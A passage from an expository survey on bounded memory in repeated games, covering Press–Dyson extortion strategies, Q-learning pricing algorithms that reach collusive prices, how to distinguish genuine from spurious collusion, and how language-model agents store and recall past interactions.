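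These conclusions depend on how the model treats memory. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) subtracts a small amount from a player's payoff for each state in the player's machine, and lets players choose machines at random. As that amount approaches zero, every outcome that the ordinary folk theorem allows in a two-player game (with punishments that do not involve randomising) becomes possible again. In the construction, players first punish each other, then run through a long prearranged sequence, and finally settle into the outcome they want, reusing some of the states from the middle phase.

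The reused states are a weakness because they accept more than one action from the opponent. Randomising hides which states these are. An opponent with no penalty for memory could build an enormous machine to find them, but the search is not worthwhile if each state reduces its payoff. A small penalty on memory therefore protects cooperation here, whereas Rubinstein's players, for whom memory is only a tie-breaker, lose it. For software agents, Hernández and Solan's random choice can represent a designer's uncertainty about which program its own program will meet.

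### When players remember different amounts

A longer memory gives a player no advantage against a fixed opponent with a shorter one. Press and Dyson (2012) explain why in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Suppose X responds only to the previous round, while Y uses the last thousand. After each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, Y cooperates some fraction of the time, depending on its older memories. If Y forgot everything older and cooperated with those four probabilities, both players' long-run scores would be the same.

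A player who remembers only one round can dictate how the two players' scores relate. Press and Dyson's formula gives the following strategy for X in the slot game.

| Previous round (X's action first) | X's payoff minus 1 | Y's payoff minus 1 | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| CD | −1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| DC | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After CC, X's chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 0.8, a change of −0.2. The change is −0.7 after CD, +0.5 after DC and 0 after DD. In each case, it equals 0.1 × (X's payoff − 1) − 0.3 × (Y's payoff − 1). Over a long game these changes must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. X's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is therefore three times Y's, whatever Y does and however much it remembers. Y's best response is to cooperate in every round, which gives Y about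 1.43 and X about 2.29.

Press and Dyson call this extortion. It depends on X's commitment to the strategy. If Y believes that X might reconsider, Y can defect and hold both players to a payoff of 1 until X offers better terms. A developer who has fixed an agent's rule in advance is in a stronger position than one whose agent adapts.

Their theorem covers a single opponent with a fixed strategy in a game without a known end, and each restriction matters. Lin, Tang and colleagues prove that in a game of known length, the best reply to a strategy with recall of k rounds may need more than any fixed amount of recall. Longer memory also helps against several opponents. For each of 152 pairs of memory-one opponents, *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) compares the best memory-one strategy with one that also uses the opponent's first two moves. The strategy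 with the longer memory always did at least as well and often did better.

In a population, a strategy also meets copies of itself. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) points out that a strategy with a longer memory can recognise these copies from a sequence of moves and treat other strategies differently. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, discuss "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate fully with copies of themselves and never let an opponent earn more than they do. No strategy that remembers only one round has both properties, but some with longer memories do.

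Memory differences can also change how severely a group can punish one of its members. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a game in which two players try to inflict a loss on a third. The third player loses 1 if it chooses West when the others play top and left, or East when they play bottom and right, and otherwise loses nothing. The two punishers succeed a quarter of the time if they randomise independently, and would succeed half the time if they could secretly coordinate on one of their two winning combinations.

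The punishers have no private channel, but they can coordinate through shared memory by following a long, random-looking sequence that each reconstructs from the rounds it remembers. A target with unlimited recall would work out the sequence and avoid the loss, but one whose recall is too short can't predict their coordinated moves. The punishers don't always need a longer memory than the target. For any fixed ratio between the target's recall and theirs, there are games in which this method works almost perfectly. Bavly and Peretz prove that the amount of hidden coordination is at most proportional to the punishers' recall divided by the target's, so it disappears if the target's memory is vastly longer. A target with exponentially more recall can predict the punishers' moves even when they randomise independently, and so loses nothing.

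When a group can punish a forgetful member more harshly, it can impose a wider range of outcomes on that member, including some that are worse for it than any the ordinary folk theorem permits. Differences in memory matter much less in two-player zero-sum games. Ben-Porath shows that, as both players' machines grow, a machine whose size is any fixed power of its opponent's still gains no lasting advantage.

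Short memories can also discipline a seller who deals with a stream of customers. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) models a patient seller who chooses high or low effort for each new customer, while the customer decides whether to trust the seller. Customers see only how often the seller chose low effort in its last K sales, and they believe it may be a type that always chooses high effort. Pei shows that even when K = 1, a seller who chooses high effort every time can secure nearly the full payoff from being trusted.

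However, customers do well in every equilibrium only if K is below a certain limit. Suppose a customer withholds trust when the chance of low effort exceeds 10 per cent, and the seller shirks once every K sales. A customer who sees one lapse in the last 5 sales puts the chance of another at about 20 per cent and stays away, while a customer who sees one in the last 20 puts it at about 5 per cent and buys. With the 20-sale record, more customers learn of each lapse, but none has a reason to punish it, so the seller can keep shirking at that rate.

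## Observed prices as memory for pricing algorithms

A pricing algorithm that stores no history can still respond to the past if the market preserves some of it. If a rival posted a price yesterday and has not changed it since, any program that can read the rival's web page can see from the current price what the rival did yesterday. Such a program is not stateless, but it needs no log of its own.

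### Firms that take turns

Maskin and Tirole (1988), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, analyse two firms that sell identical goods and take turns changing their prices. Each price stays in force for two periods, so each firm chooses its price while its rival's is fixed. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally between them if the prices are the same. The rival's current price therefore affects today's profit, and a firm that considers only what affects its profit can still match or undercut a price cut.

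If the firms set prices simultaneously, last round's prices don't affect this round's profit. The firms can then only repeat an equilibrium of the one-round game, as with Markov strategies in the slot game. For identical goods, this means a price at or close to cost.

Maskin and Tirole's example has seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6, and no production costs. Total profit at those prices is proportional to 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0, so the firms together earn most at 1/2. The table shows two rules, each an equilibrium if both firms follow it and are patient enough.

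| Rival's standing price | Response under the steady-price rule | Response under the price-cycle rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 or 1/2, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 5/6, at random |

Under the steady-price rule, both firms charge 1/2 and earn 4.5 each per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1/3 earns 8 at once. Its rival then charges 1/6 and takes all the customers. On its next turn, the first firm can do no better than return to 1/2, where it earns nothing until the rival follows. The firm therefore earns 8 over three periods if it cuts its price, compared with 4.5(1 + δ + δ²) if it stays at 1/2, which is nearly 13.5 for a very patient firm. Cutting to 1/3 is unprofitable if δ is above about 0.51.

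The firms can fight this price war without a record of who started it, because the rule uses only the rival's current price. It treats a firm that cut first the same as one that retaliated. At a price of 1/6, each firm wants the other to raise its price first, and both randomise between waiting and raising. The war has to last long enough to deter a cut, but if it were too costly, the rival would prefer to give in immediately.

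Under the price-cycle rule, the firms undercut each other step by step until the price reaches zero. Eventually one firm raises its price to 5/6 and the cycle starts again. Each firm cuts its price because it expects the other to do so anyway. Very patient firms in this example still earn a combined profit of about 4.7 per period, slightly more than half the maximum of 9. Maskin and Tirole prove that combined profit is at least half the maximum in any symmetric equilibrium of this kind. Since both rules work in the same market with the same information, a visible standing price makes a stable high price possible but does not guarantee it.

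### Rules that sellers write in advance

Many online sellers use repricing software that follows simple if-then rules. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, ran an online experiment with such a tool. Participants competed in pairs, each writing a rule that then set their prices for 50 rounds. The two sellers took turns changing their prices, which were whole numbers from 2 to 10. In each round, the seller with the lower price sold one unit at that price, with ties broken at random. A rule could depend on the current prices and on whether its owner had made the last sale.

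The tool allowed 67,068 distinct rules, few enough for Hillenbrand and colleagues to calculate the payoffs from every pairing. They found that one type of rule could sustain any price above the minimum in equilibrium. A seller using it keeps its price the same after a sale and otherwise matches the rival's price.

If both sellers follow this rule and open at 10, each earns 5 a round on average, or 250 over the game. A seller that opens at 9 makes the first sale, and possibly the second, before its rival matches the price. After that, the two split the sales at 9 and each earns 4.5 a round on average, so the seller that opened lower ends up with about 232. Going back to 10 wouldn't help, because its rival would stay at 9 and make every sale.

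Always matching the rival's price is slightly less secure, because a seller using that rule also follows the rival's price back up. An opponent can start one unit lower, win the first sale and then charge the full price, gaining less than 1 per cent. The usual argument that collusion unravels from a known last round does not apply to either rule, because a rule cannot depend on the round number and nobody can change it during the game.

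Participants rarely wrote such rules unprompted. In the basic version of the experiment, matching rules, including those that hold after a sale, made up about 8 per cent of all rules, and the market price averaged 3.43. In another version, the software recommended a matching rule with an opening price of 10 and provided a button that filled it in. The share of matching rules rose to 40 per cent and the average price to about 5.28. Much of this increase depended on both sellers receiving the recommendation. When Hillenbrand and colleagues paired these sellers' first rules with rules from the basic version, prices were only 0.63 higher than when both rules came from the basic version.

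Language models also wrote the rules, without any recommendation. Models that reasoned at length before answering mostly chose matching rules with high opening prices, and 15 pairs of them averaged 5.20. Llama 3.3, an older model without this reasoning mode, produced lower prices than people did in the basic version.

### Learning from last period's prices

A learning algorithm has to discover a rule by trial and error. Most experiments on the subject use *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. The programmer decides what counts as a state. If the state is last period's prices, the algorithm can respond to them even when firms set prices simultaneously and the old prices no longer affect profit.

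The estimates form a table with a row for each state and a column for each price that the algorithm can charge. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and choosing the best-looking price in every later period. After each period, the algorithm updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state (the prices both firms just charged), and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the algorithm moves its old estimate towards the new evidence in the square brackets.

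For example, suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the entry for keeping a high price is 6.0. The algorithm keeps its price, earns 0.34 and reaches a state whose best entry is 6.1. The term in brackets is 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.1, or about 6.14, so the entry rises to about 6.02. If the algorithm undercuts instead, it might earn 0.41 but reach a state in which the rival charges a low price and the best entry is only 5.6. The term in brackets is then 5.73. The algorithm can therefore learn that a price cut that raises profit now lowers it later, even though nobody programmed it to expect punishment. It also has to choose prices at random sometimes, to learn about those it would otherwise never try.

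A Q-learner of this kind has two forms of memory. The table summarises all its experience so far, but each entry changes slowly. The state contains only the last period's prices and changes as soon as they do. Once learning has finished and the table is fixed, a rival's conduct can affect the algorithm's later prices only through the state.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such algorithms set prices simultaneously for similar but not identical products. Each could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the one-round equilibrium to slightly above the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit. The state was the two prices from the previous period, so each table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The algorithms started by choosing at random and experimented less over time. They were counted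 as converged once neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

(average profit − one-round equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − one-round equilibrium profit).

"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" measures collusion between Q-learning algorithms by their average profit gain, which is 0 per cent under competition and 100 per cent under perfect collusion. It reports average gains of 70 to 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation rate, with 1,000 sessions for each. The gain was much smaller in conditions where punishment could not work. It fell to 16 per cent when the discount factor was lowered from 0.95 to 0.35, and rounding prices to the available grid could account for up to 12 percentage points of that. The gain was also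 modest when the algorithms had no record of past prices, though other memoryless Q-learners have reached high prices.

High prices alone do not prove that the algorithms punish price cuts, because the algorithms may not have learned that a cut would be profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price after learning had finished, then let both follow their learned strategies. Punishment followed for a limited time, and then prices gradually returned to their earlier level.

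With a one-period memory, the algorithms can do this only if the prices show how far the punishment has progressed, as in the earlier example of shops that charge $8.03, $8.02 and $8.01. Calvano and colleagues also suggest that having many possible prices may compensate for a short memory.

They also checked whether each algorithm's strategy was the best response to the other's. In the settings they examined most closely, this was true in about half the sessions at the prices the algorithms actually reached, and the average shortfall was only 0.2 per cent of the attainable payoff. The strategies were very rarely best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories that never occurred in normal play. Even across all these histories, the algorithms lost less than 2 per cent on average, so their punishments were imperfect but not wildly irrational.

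The main practical objection is that this kind of learning is slow. At mid-range settings, convergence took 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years for a shop that changes its price once an hour. Calvano and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept and note that prices begin to rise well before convergence.

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Timo Klein has Q-learning algorithms take turns setting prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. Ye (2025) writes in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* that these algorithms can also reach stable collusion. Calvano and colleagues question whether prices stay fixed between turns, since software can change them very quickly, and warn that committing to a price may itself make coordination easier. Hillenbrand and colleagues defend alternating moves, arguing that sellers on real platforms change their prices at different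 times.

### Changing what the algorithm can observe

A longer price record allows more elaborate strategies, but a tabular Q-learner has to learn a separate row for every possible record. With two firms each choosing among 15 prices, one period of recall requires 225 rows, two periods require 50,625, and three require about 11.4 million.

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared these three lengths in a market modelled on Calvano and colleagues'. Prices fell as the record grew longer but stayed above the one-round equilibrium. This is weak evidence that a longer memory makes algorithms more competitive, because the lower prices may reflect unfinished learning. Each run lasted a million periods, and an algorithm updates only one entry in its table per period. With three periods of recall,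 the table has about 171 million entries, so the algorithm could update fewer than 1 per cent of them.

Deng and colleagues then removed the rival's prices from the state, so each algorithm's state included only its own past prices. Prices ended close to the one-round equilibrium when the state covered one or two periods, and higher when it covered three. Like players with self-reactive strategies, these algorithms cannot punish a rival once learning has stopped, so any high prices they charge cannot depend on a threat to retaliate.

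The same restriction can nevertheless help high prices last when algorithms meet unfamiliar rivals. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) trained algorithms in pairs, with both firms' last prices as the state, and then matched them with algorithms from other training runs. Collusion broke down, and the algorithms mostly played the one-round equilibrium. Further learning could restore high prices, but only after many more periods. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, because each algorithm had adapted too closely to its training partner. For example, a pair may have learned to treat a particular price as a signal for one more round of punishment, which a new rival would not recognize. Algorithms that observed only their own past price had to learn simpler patterns, and under some market conditions their high prices survived the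 change of rival.

Firms may also need to condition their prices on the same market information. Ye added the current level of demand, high or low, to the algorithms' record of past prices. With a high discount factor, the algorithms mostly charged the same price at both demand levels. After a forced price cut, they kept prices low for some time and then raised them back abruptly, whereas Calvano and colleagues' algorithms raised them gradually. With a medium discount factor, they charged less when demand was high, which is when undercutting would have brought the largest immediate gain. This pattern broke down when only one algorithm observed demand, because the other responded to low prices during high demand as if they were defections. The resulting price wars kept prices low at both demand levels.

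Many recent pricing systems replace the table with a neural network, which can make estimates for states it has never encountered. Deng and colleagues tested two such methods, both with the rival's last price in the state. In the market modelled on the one used by Calvano and colleagues, tables produced a profit gain of about 0.6. The gain was about 0.1 for deep Q-networks, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and near 0 for proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the strategy directly. Not every learning algorithm that can see a rival's prices therefore learns to collude.

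*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) uses the same kind of market but a different state representation, and its deep Q-networks reached clearly higher prices. Banerjee compresses eight periods of prices, which could take more than six quintillion forms, into 375 states. Each state records the approximate level of both prices, the direction in which the rival's price has moved, and how long it has moved that way. Across 100 runs, the average price was 1.646, which was 11.75 per cent above the one-round equilibrium of 1.473 but below the monopoly price of 1.925.

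Banerjee also tested how the trained algorithms responded to five-period changes in a rival's price. On average, an algorithm lowered its price by 0.73 of a step when the rival's price fell by two steps on the price grid, and raised it by 1.27 steps when the rival's price rose by two. One would expect firms protecting a high price to accommodate rises and punish cuts in this way. Earlier work by Epivent and Lambin, which Banerjee cites, found that standard Q-learners also punished price rises, which is harder to reconcile with a sensible commercial strategy.

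However, the actions available to Banerjee's algorithms may explain part of their behaviour. Each action sets a price relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or undercutting it by one step. An algorithm that always matched would follow every price cut and rise without using its 375 states.

A second experiment provides better evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high. Banerjee introduced a scheme that temporarily guarantees some customers to a seller that cuts its price deeply enough. The algorithms had the same states and actions as before, but retaliation now did less harm to a seller that undercut. Prices ended 6.23 per cent above the one-round equilibrium, about half the previous margin. In a test that forced a price cut, the cut was profitable with the scheme but not without it.

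### Which outcomes learning can reach

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* proves a folk theorem for learning algorithms with finite recall. The theorem covers the same range of outcomes as Barlo and colleagues' theorem for patient players with limited recall, but uses equilibria in which deviating makes a player worse off after every possible history. Small errors in a player's estimates therefore do not change which action looks best.

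Each such equilibrium has a set of Q-tables that contain the true long-run value of every action when all players follow the equilibrium. If the algorithms start with tables close enough to these and use small enough learning steps, then with high probability their preferred actions match the equilibrium in every period. Their expected payoffs are also close to the target. The algorithms learn independently and may have different lengths of recall.

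The starting condition severely limits how far the theorem applies to real markets. Algorithms that start close enough to an equilibrium already prefer its actions, so the theorem shows that learning is unlikely to disrupt collusion once it is in place. It does not show whether or how often algorithms starting elsewhere would find a collusive equilibrium. The necessary tables can also be impractically large. The 24 rounds of recall that sustained turn-taking in the slot game would require a row for each of about 280 trillion possible records.

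*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) studies algorithms that start from a blank table of estimates. The firms recall one period and experiment at random for a limited time, favouring prices with higher estimates. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and, by chance, all the firms charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. The estimate for that price becomes positive, while the estimates for untried prices remain at zero. When experimentation ends, each firm chooses the price with the highest estimate and so charges the high price forever.

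Chica and colleagues prove that firms can become locked into a high price in this way with positive probability, and they calculate a lower bound on that probability. The same reasoning applies to the competitive price, so the outcome depends on which prices the firms happen to try. A random starting table can also favour one price before the firms have learned anything. Chica and colleagues also describe related work on the prisoner's dilemma, in which Bertrand and colleagues (2025) show that Q-learners sharing a single table can learn win-stay, lose-shift if their initial estimates are optimistic enough.

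The locked-in firms have a record of last period's prices but do not need it to keep their own prices high. They do so because they have never learned that undercutting would pay. Chica and colleagues call a strategy of high prices without punishment or reward "naive collusion" and show that it is generally not an equilibrium. They also give conditions under which the learned table produces grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. If a firm began to experiment again, undercutting would be profitable against naive collusion but would lead to a permanent price war against grim trigger.

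## High prices without a record of past prices

A firm that has never learned that undercutting is profitable does not need a record of its rival's prices to keep its own price high, so a programmer could leave the record out. *Memoryless Q-learning* leaves it out and uses only one state, so the table of estimates has a single row with one entry per price. The algorithm charges the price with the highest entry, apart from occasional random experiments, and its choice cannot depend directly on the rival's last move.

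Two stateless players who maximise their own payoffs cannot sustain a high price in equilibrium, yet stateless Q-learners often reach one in simulations. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, found collusive behaviour among Q-learning firms that chose quantities instead of prices and had no way to punish each other or communicate.

### How two learners raise each other's estimates

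Consider again two shops that each earn 2 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts alone earns 3 and leaves its rival with 0. After each round, a shop updates only the entry for the price it has just charged. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the rule is

new entry = 0.9 × old entry + 0.1 × (profit + 0.9 × highest entry).

Suppose both shops start with an entry of 15.00 for the high price and 15.08 for the low one, and shop A happens to experiment in round 5.

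| Round | A's price and profit | B's price and profit | A's entries afterwards (high, low) | B's entries afterwards (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, 1 | low, 1 | 15.00, 15.03 | 15.00, 15.03 |
| 2 | low, 1 | low, 1 | 15.00, 14.98 | 15.00, 14.98 |
| 3 | high, 2 | high, 2 | 15.05, 14.98 | 15.05, 14.98 |
| 4 | high, 2 | high, 2 | 15.10, 14.98 | 15.10, 14.98 |
| 5 | low, 3 | high, 0 | 15.10, 15.14 | 14.95, 14.98 |
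| 6 | low, 1 | low, 1 | 15.10, 15.09 | 14.95, 14.93 |
| 7 | high, 2 | high, 2 | 15.15, 15.09 | 15.00, 14.93 |

An entry of 15 corresponds to a profit of 1.5 per round. The low price earns less than that in rounds 1 and 2, so its entry falls below the unchanged entry for the high price, and both shops switch to the high price at the same time. The high price then earns more than 1.5, so its entry rises. A's experiment in round 5 makes the low price look best to A, and B's resulting loss makes the high price look worse to B. Both charge the low price in round 6, earn only 1, and return to the high price in round 7.

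Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this mechanism "spontaneous coupling". The algorithms experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their profit estimates tend to rise and fall together. A shop's estimate for the high price comes mostly from rounds in which both shops charged it, and its estimate for the low price soon reflects rounds in which both charged the low price. In effect, the shop compares a profit of 2 with a profit of 1, when it should compare the 2 it earns by matching a high price with the 3 it would earn by undercutting it.

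Banchio and Mantegazza simulated algorithms playing a family of prisoner's dilemmas in which two players can each put $2 into a pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. The algorithms learned to defect when g was low, but cooperated most of the time when it was high, with irregular spells of defection.

### A trace of the past, but not a threat

Someone who saw only the prices in the table could mistake round 6 for a punishment. A cuts its price, both shops charge the low price for one round, and both then return to the high price, as two players using win-stay, lose-shift would.

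A's price cut lowered B's entry for the high price from 15.10 to 14.95, so B's entries contain a trace of the cut. While learning continues, these entries therefore give a memoryless Q-learner finite memory in the sense used earlier. "Memoryless" means only that the learner has no record of past prices.

This trace doesn't work as a threat, however. B's entry reflects only B's own profit, not its cause, so a sudden drop in demand that cost B the same amount would have had the same effect. A's estimates can't represent a threat either. The update adds 0.9 times the highest entry whichever price A has just charged, so the estimates can't show that a price cut leads to lower future profits, as they could if the algorithm used past prices as its state.

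Once learning stops, the entries are fixed and each shop charges the same price forever, so B would keep its price high however often A undercut it.

### Whether the high prices last

A shop may not learn that undercutting is profitable if it experiments too few times. Suppose both shops' entries have reached 20 for the high price and 18 for the low one. Charging the high price gives 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, so the entry for that price stays at 20. A single experiment with the low price earns 3 but raises the entry for that price only from 18 to 18.3. A shop would need eleven such experiments, each against a rival charging the high price, before its entry for the low price exceeded 20. If both shops stop experimenting sooner, they charge the high price forever.

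Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study markets in which the cheaper firm makes all the sales. In the August 2026 version, they prove that memoryless Q-learners that don't experiment can settle permanently on any price, as long as both charge the same one. If the firms keep experimenting at a small constant rate, only the competitive outcome is stable, in the sense that the long-run share of time they spend at any other outcome approaches zero as the rate does. This is because a single experiment can move the firms away from any other resting point, and a series of such moves leads to the competitive outcome, which takes at least two experiments to leave.

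This process can be extremely slow because experiments also undo progress. When a firm randomly tries an unprofitably low price, the update uses the highest entry as that price's future value, which makes the estimate too high. The firms may later undercut each other down to such prices, earn less than the entries imply, and jump back to higher prices together. Each jump reduces these overestimates, but new experiments raise them again.

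Xu and Zhao find that the time firms need to reach the competitive outcome grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. When they prevented at least one firm from trying unprofitable prices, the firms reached the competitive outcome in a reasonable time.

This makes earlier experiments harder to interpret. Calvano and colleagues found that profits fell when the discount factor was low, as we would expect if punishment kept prices high. But a high discount factor also prolongs high prices among algorithms that cannot punish, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of a threat of punishment.

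In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, by contrast, players who start with suitable estimates can keep returning to cooperation indefinitely if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). The slot game is equivalent to their game with g = 4/3, so its threshold is about 0.29.

The two results use different approximations. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps shrink toward zero and assume that both players start with the same estimates, so their estimates stay the same. Xu and Zhao keep the steps at a fixed size, so chance differences between the players can build up until both end up defecting. In their simulations with a 1 in 100,000 chance of experimenting per round, cooperation appeared only when g was about 1.6 or more, well above its value in the slot game. Algorithms in practice take steps of a fixed size, so Xu and Zhao's theorem is probably the better guide to where they end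 up, though a market may change long before they get there.

The way an algorithm experiments also matters. Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (2024) gives a formula, based on the learning rate and the payoffs, for whether memoryless players learn to cooperate as they stop experimenting. Under logit exploration, an algorithm tries an action less often the worse it estimates that action to be. This makes cooperation easier to sustain, because players rarely test an action that looks bad. Xu and Zhao's theorem does not cover logit exploration. According to Chica and colleagues' summary, Dolgopolov finds that cooperation is possible under this rule only if learning is fast enough. The players in Dolgopolov's model give no weight to future payoffs, so a threat of later punishment could not explain their cooperation.

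Using information about the current round better can remove the problem. Suppose that after each round, a shop works out what every price would have earned against its rival's actual price and updates all its entries. It would then compare 3 with 2 and learn that undercutting pays. Xu and Zhao prove that algorithms of this kind always end up at the competitive outcome, even without experiments. Information about a rival's price can make a market more competitive if an algorithm uses it to evaluate alternatives, although other algorithms can use it to learn to punish.

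### When firms change prices at different times

In the example above, both shops return to the high price in the same round. If A alone could change its price in round 7, it would earn nothing while B's price stayed low, and A's entry for the high price would fall again.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) tests how much this timing matters. (Elsewhere, "asynchronous" can mean that an algorithm updates only the entry for the action it chose.) Each firm changes its price at random times, and q is the probability that its rival changes price at the same moment. With memoryless algorithms choosing among 20 prices, profits were close to the competitive level when the firms never changed price at the same time, and generally rose with q.

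Conjeaud and colleagues also ran two memoryless algorithms that could choose only a high or a low price. For the first 100,000 updates, the algorithms changed prices at the same time and alternated between cooperation and defection. After they switched to changing prices at separate times, their estimates fell and they defected most of the time.

By contrast, algorithms that could see the rival's current price kept their profits high even when they never moved simultaneously, and they still showed a pattern of punishing price cuts and then returning to high prices. When they could see only the rival's average price since their own last update, high profits again depended on simultaneous moves. Memoryless collusion is therefore more plausible in repeated auctions, where everyone bids at once, than among online shops that reprice on their own schedules. Separate schedules lose much of their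 protective effect against collusion if rivals can read each other's current prices.

### A case where memory lowered profits

In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (Xu, Zhang and Zhao, 2024), two Q-learning firms with no record of past prices collude by dividing up customers. The firms can see which market segment each customer is in. When otherwise identical customers were split into several segments, one firm charged less than the other in more than 86 per cent of the segments.

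Rational firms could sustain such a division by threatening to invade each other's segments. These algorithms don't need a threat, because each update to an estimate includes the highest estimate for the next customer's segment. Profits in a firm's own segments therefore also raise its estimates for the prices it charges in the segments it has conceded, which discourages it from changing those prices.

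Xu and colleagues then gave the algorithms one period of memory, consisting of both firms' last prices and the previous customer's segment. Collusion was "much lower" than without memory. This suggests that more memory doesn't always lead to higher prices, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the version with memory also used 20 possible prices and 100 runs, compared with 200 prices and 1,000 runs in the main experiment.

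The algorithms with memory also had far less experience with each table entry. With four segments, the table grew from 800 entries to 128,000 while the exploration schedule stayed the same, so the average number of random trials per entry fell from about 400 to fewer than 3.

### Telling punishment from incomplete learning

According to Chica and colleagues, Calvano and co-authors in 2023 distinguished *genuine* collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain high prices, from *spurious* collusion, in which prices are high only because the algorithms have not discovered that undercutting would be profitable.

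The forced price cut described earlier can tell the two apart if the experimenter also checks whether the cut is still profitable after the rival responds. The experimenter must stop the learning first, or they would mistake B's price change in round 6 of the example above for retaliation. A memoryless algorithm with fixed estimates cannot respond to a price cut, so if undercutting it raises the other firm's profit, the high price was spurious.

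A firm that lowers its price after a rival's cut may be punishing the rival, or it may just be choosing the most profitable reply to the rival's current price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) separates the two by calculating how a firm that always chose the most profitable reply would have reacted, then subtracting that reaction from the observed one. In the experiment, Q-learning tables set prices in a market based on Calvano and colleagues'. The researchers randomly varied whether agents kept the same partner and whether they could see its prices. Where prices were visible and the rival could detect the cut, the most profitable reply accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment. The evidence on whether keeping a partner led to more punishment was inconclusive.

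Agents that kept the same partner still earned higher profits when prices were hidden and the part of the agent that set prices could not detect a price cut. Their average profit gain was 0.53, compared with 0.23 for agents that changed partners. Spontaneous coupling may explain the difference, because two agents that keep meeting learn from the same sequence of prices even if neither has a record of the other's conduct. Arslan and colleagues tested several predictions of this explanation, and only about half held.

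Testing only for punishment would have found nothing in the hidden-price markets, so it was more informative to check whether a price cut would be profitable. For 80 per cent of the starting points tested with permanent partners, a cut of four steps on the price grid was immediately profitable and went unanswered.

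## Where a language-model agent keeps its past

A language-model agent can draw on its weights, the text in its context window, and files and databases outside the model, from which software copies text into the prompt. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory research, uses the same three categories. Another survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. An event lost at any of these steps can't affect what the agent does.

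For example, a purchasing agent might order parts from the same supplier's agent on the first of each month. Cooperation means that the purchasing agent pays in advance and the supplier delivers on time. In March the supplier's agent promises delivery by the 10th, the purchasing agent pays in advance, and the parts arrive on the 24th. The buyer's firm wants its agent to punish the supplier for two months by paying only on delivery in April and May, then go back to paying in advance in June.

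The parts arrived three weeks after the March meeting, so the meeting's transcript doesn't show that the supplier broke its promise. The delivery date is in the warehouse's system. Before any kind of memory can help, the agent must look up that date or somebody must tell it.

| Storage | Who writes it | Who reads it | How long it lasts | Closest game-theoretic object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The software that calls the model | The model, at every call | Until it outgrows the context window or the developer drops it | Recall of k rounds |
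| Automatic summary | A model | The model, at every later call | Until the next summary replaces it | Finite memory |
| Notes in files | The agent | The agent, when it opens the file | Until somebody edits or deletes it | Finite memory |
| Searchable conversations | The software that saves them | The agent, but only the passages a search returns | Until deletion | Full history with unreliable access |
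| Operator log | The provider's or developer's software | People at the provider or developer | A fixed period, often | A record that another player holds |
| Shared workspace | Any agent with permission to write | Any agent with permission to read | Until somebody edits or deletes it | A public record within a group |
| Weights | The model's developer, through training | Every copy of the model | Until further training or a new model | A change of strategy |

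### Transcripts and summaries

If the context window holds three months of meetings, the agent can recall three rounds. It can see the March meeting in April, May and June, so it can carry out the punishment and tell when it is over. In July the earliest meeting it can see is April's, in which it refused to pay in advance, and it may no longer be able to see why it refused.

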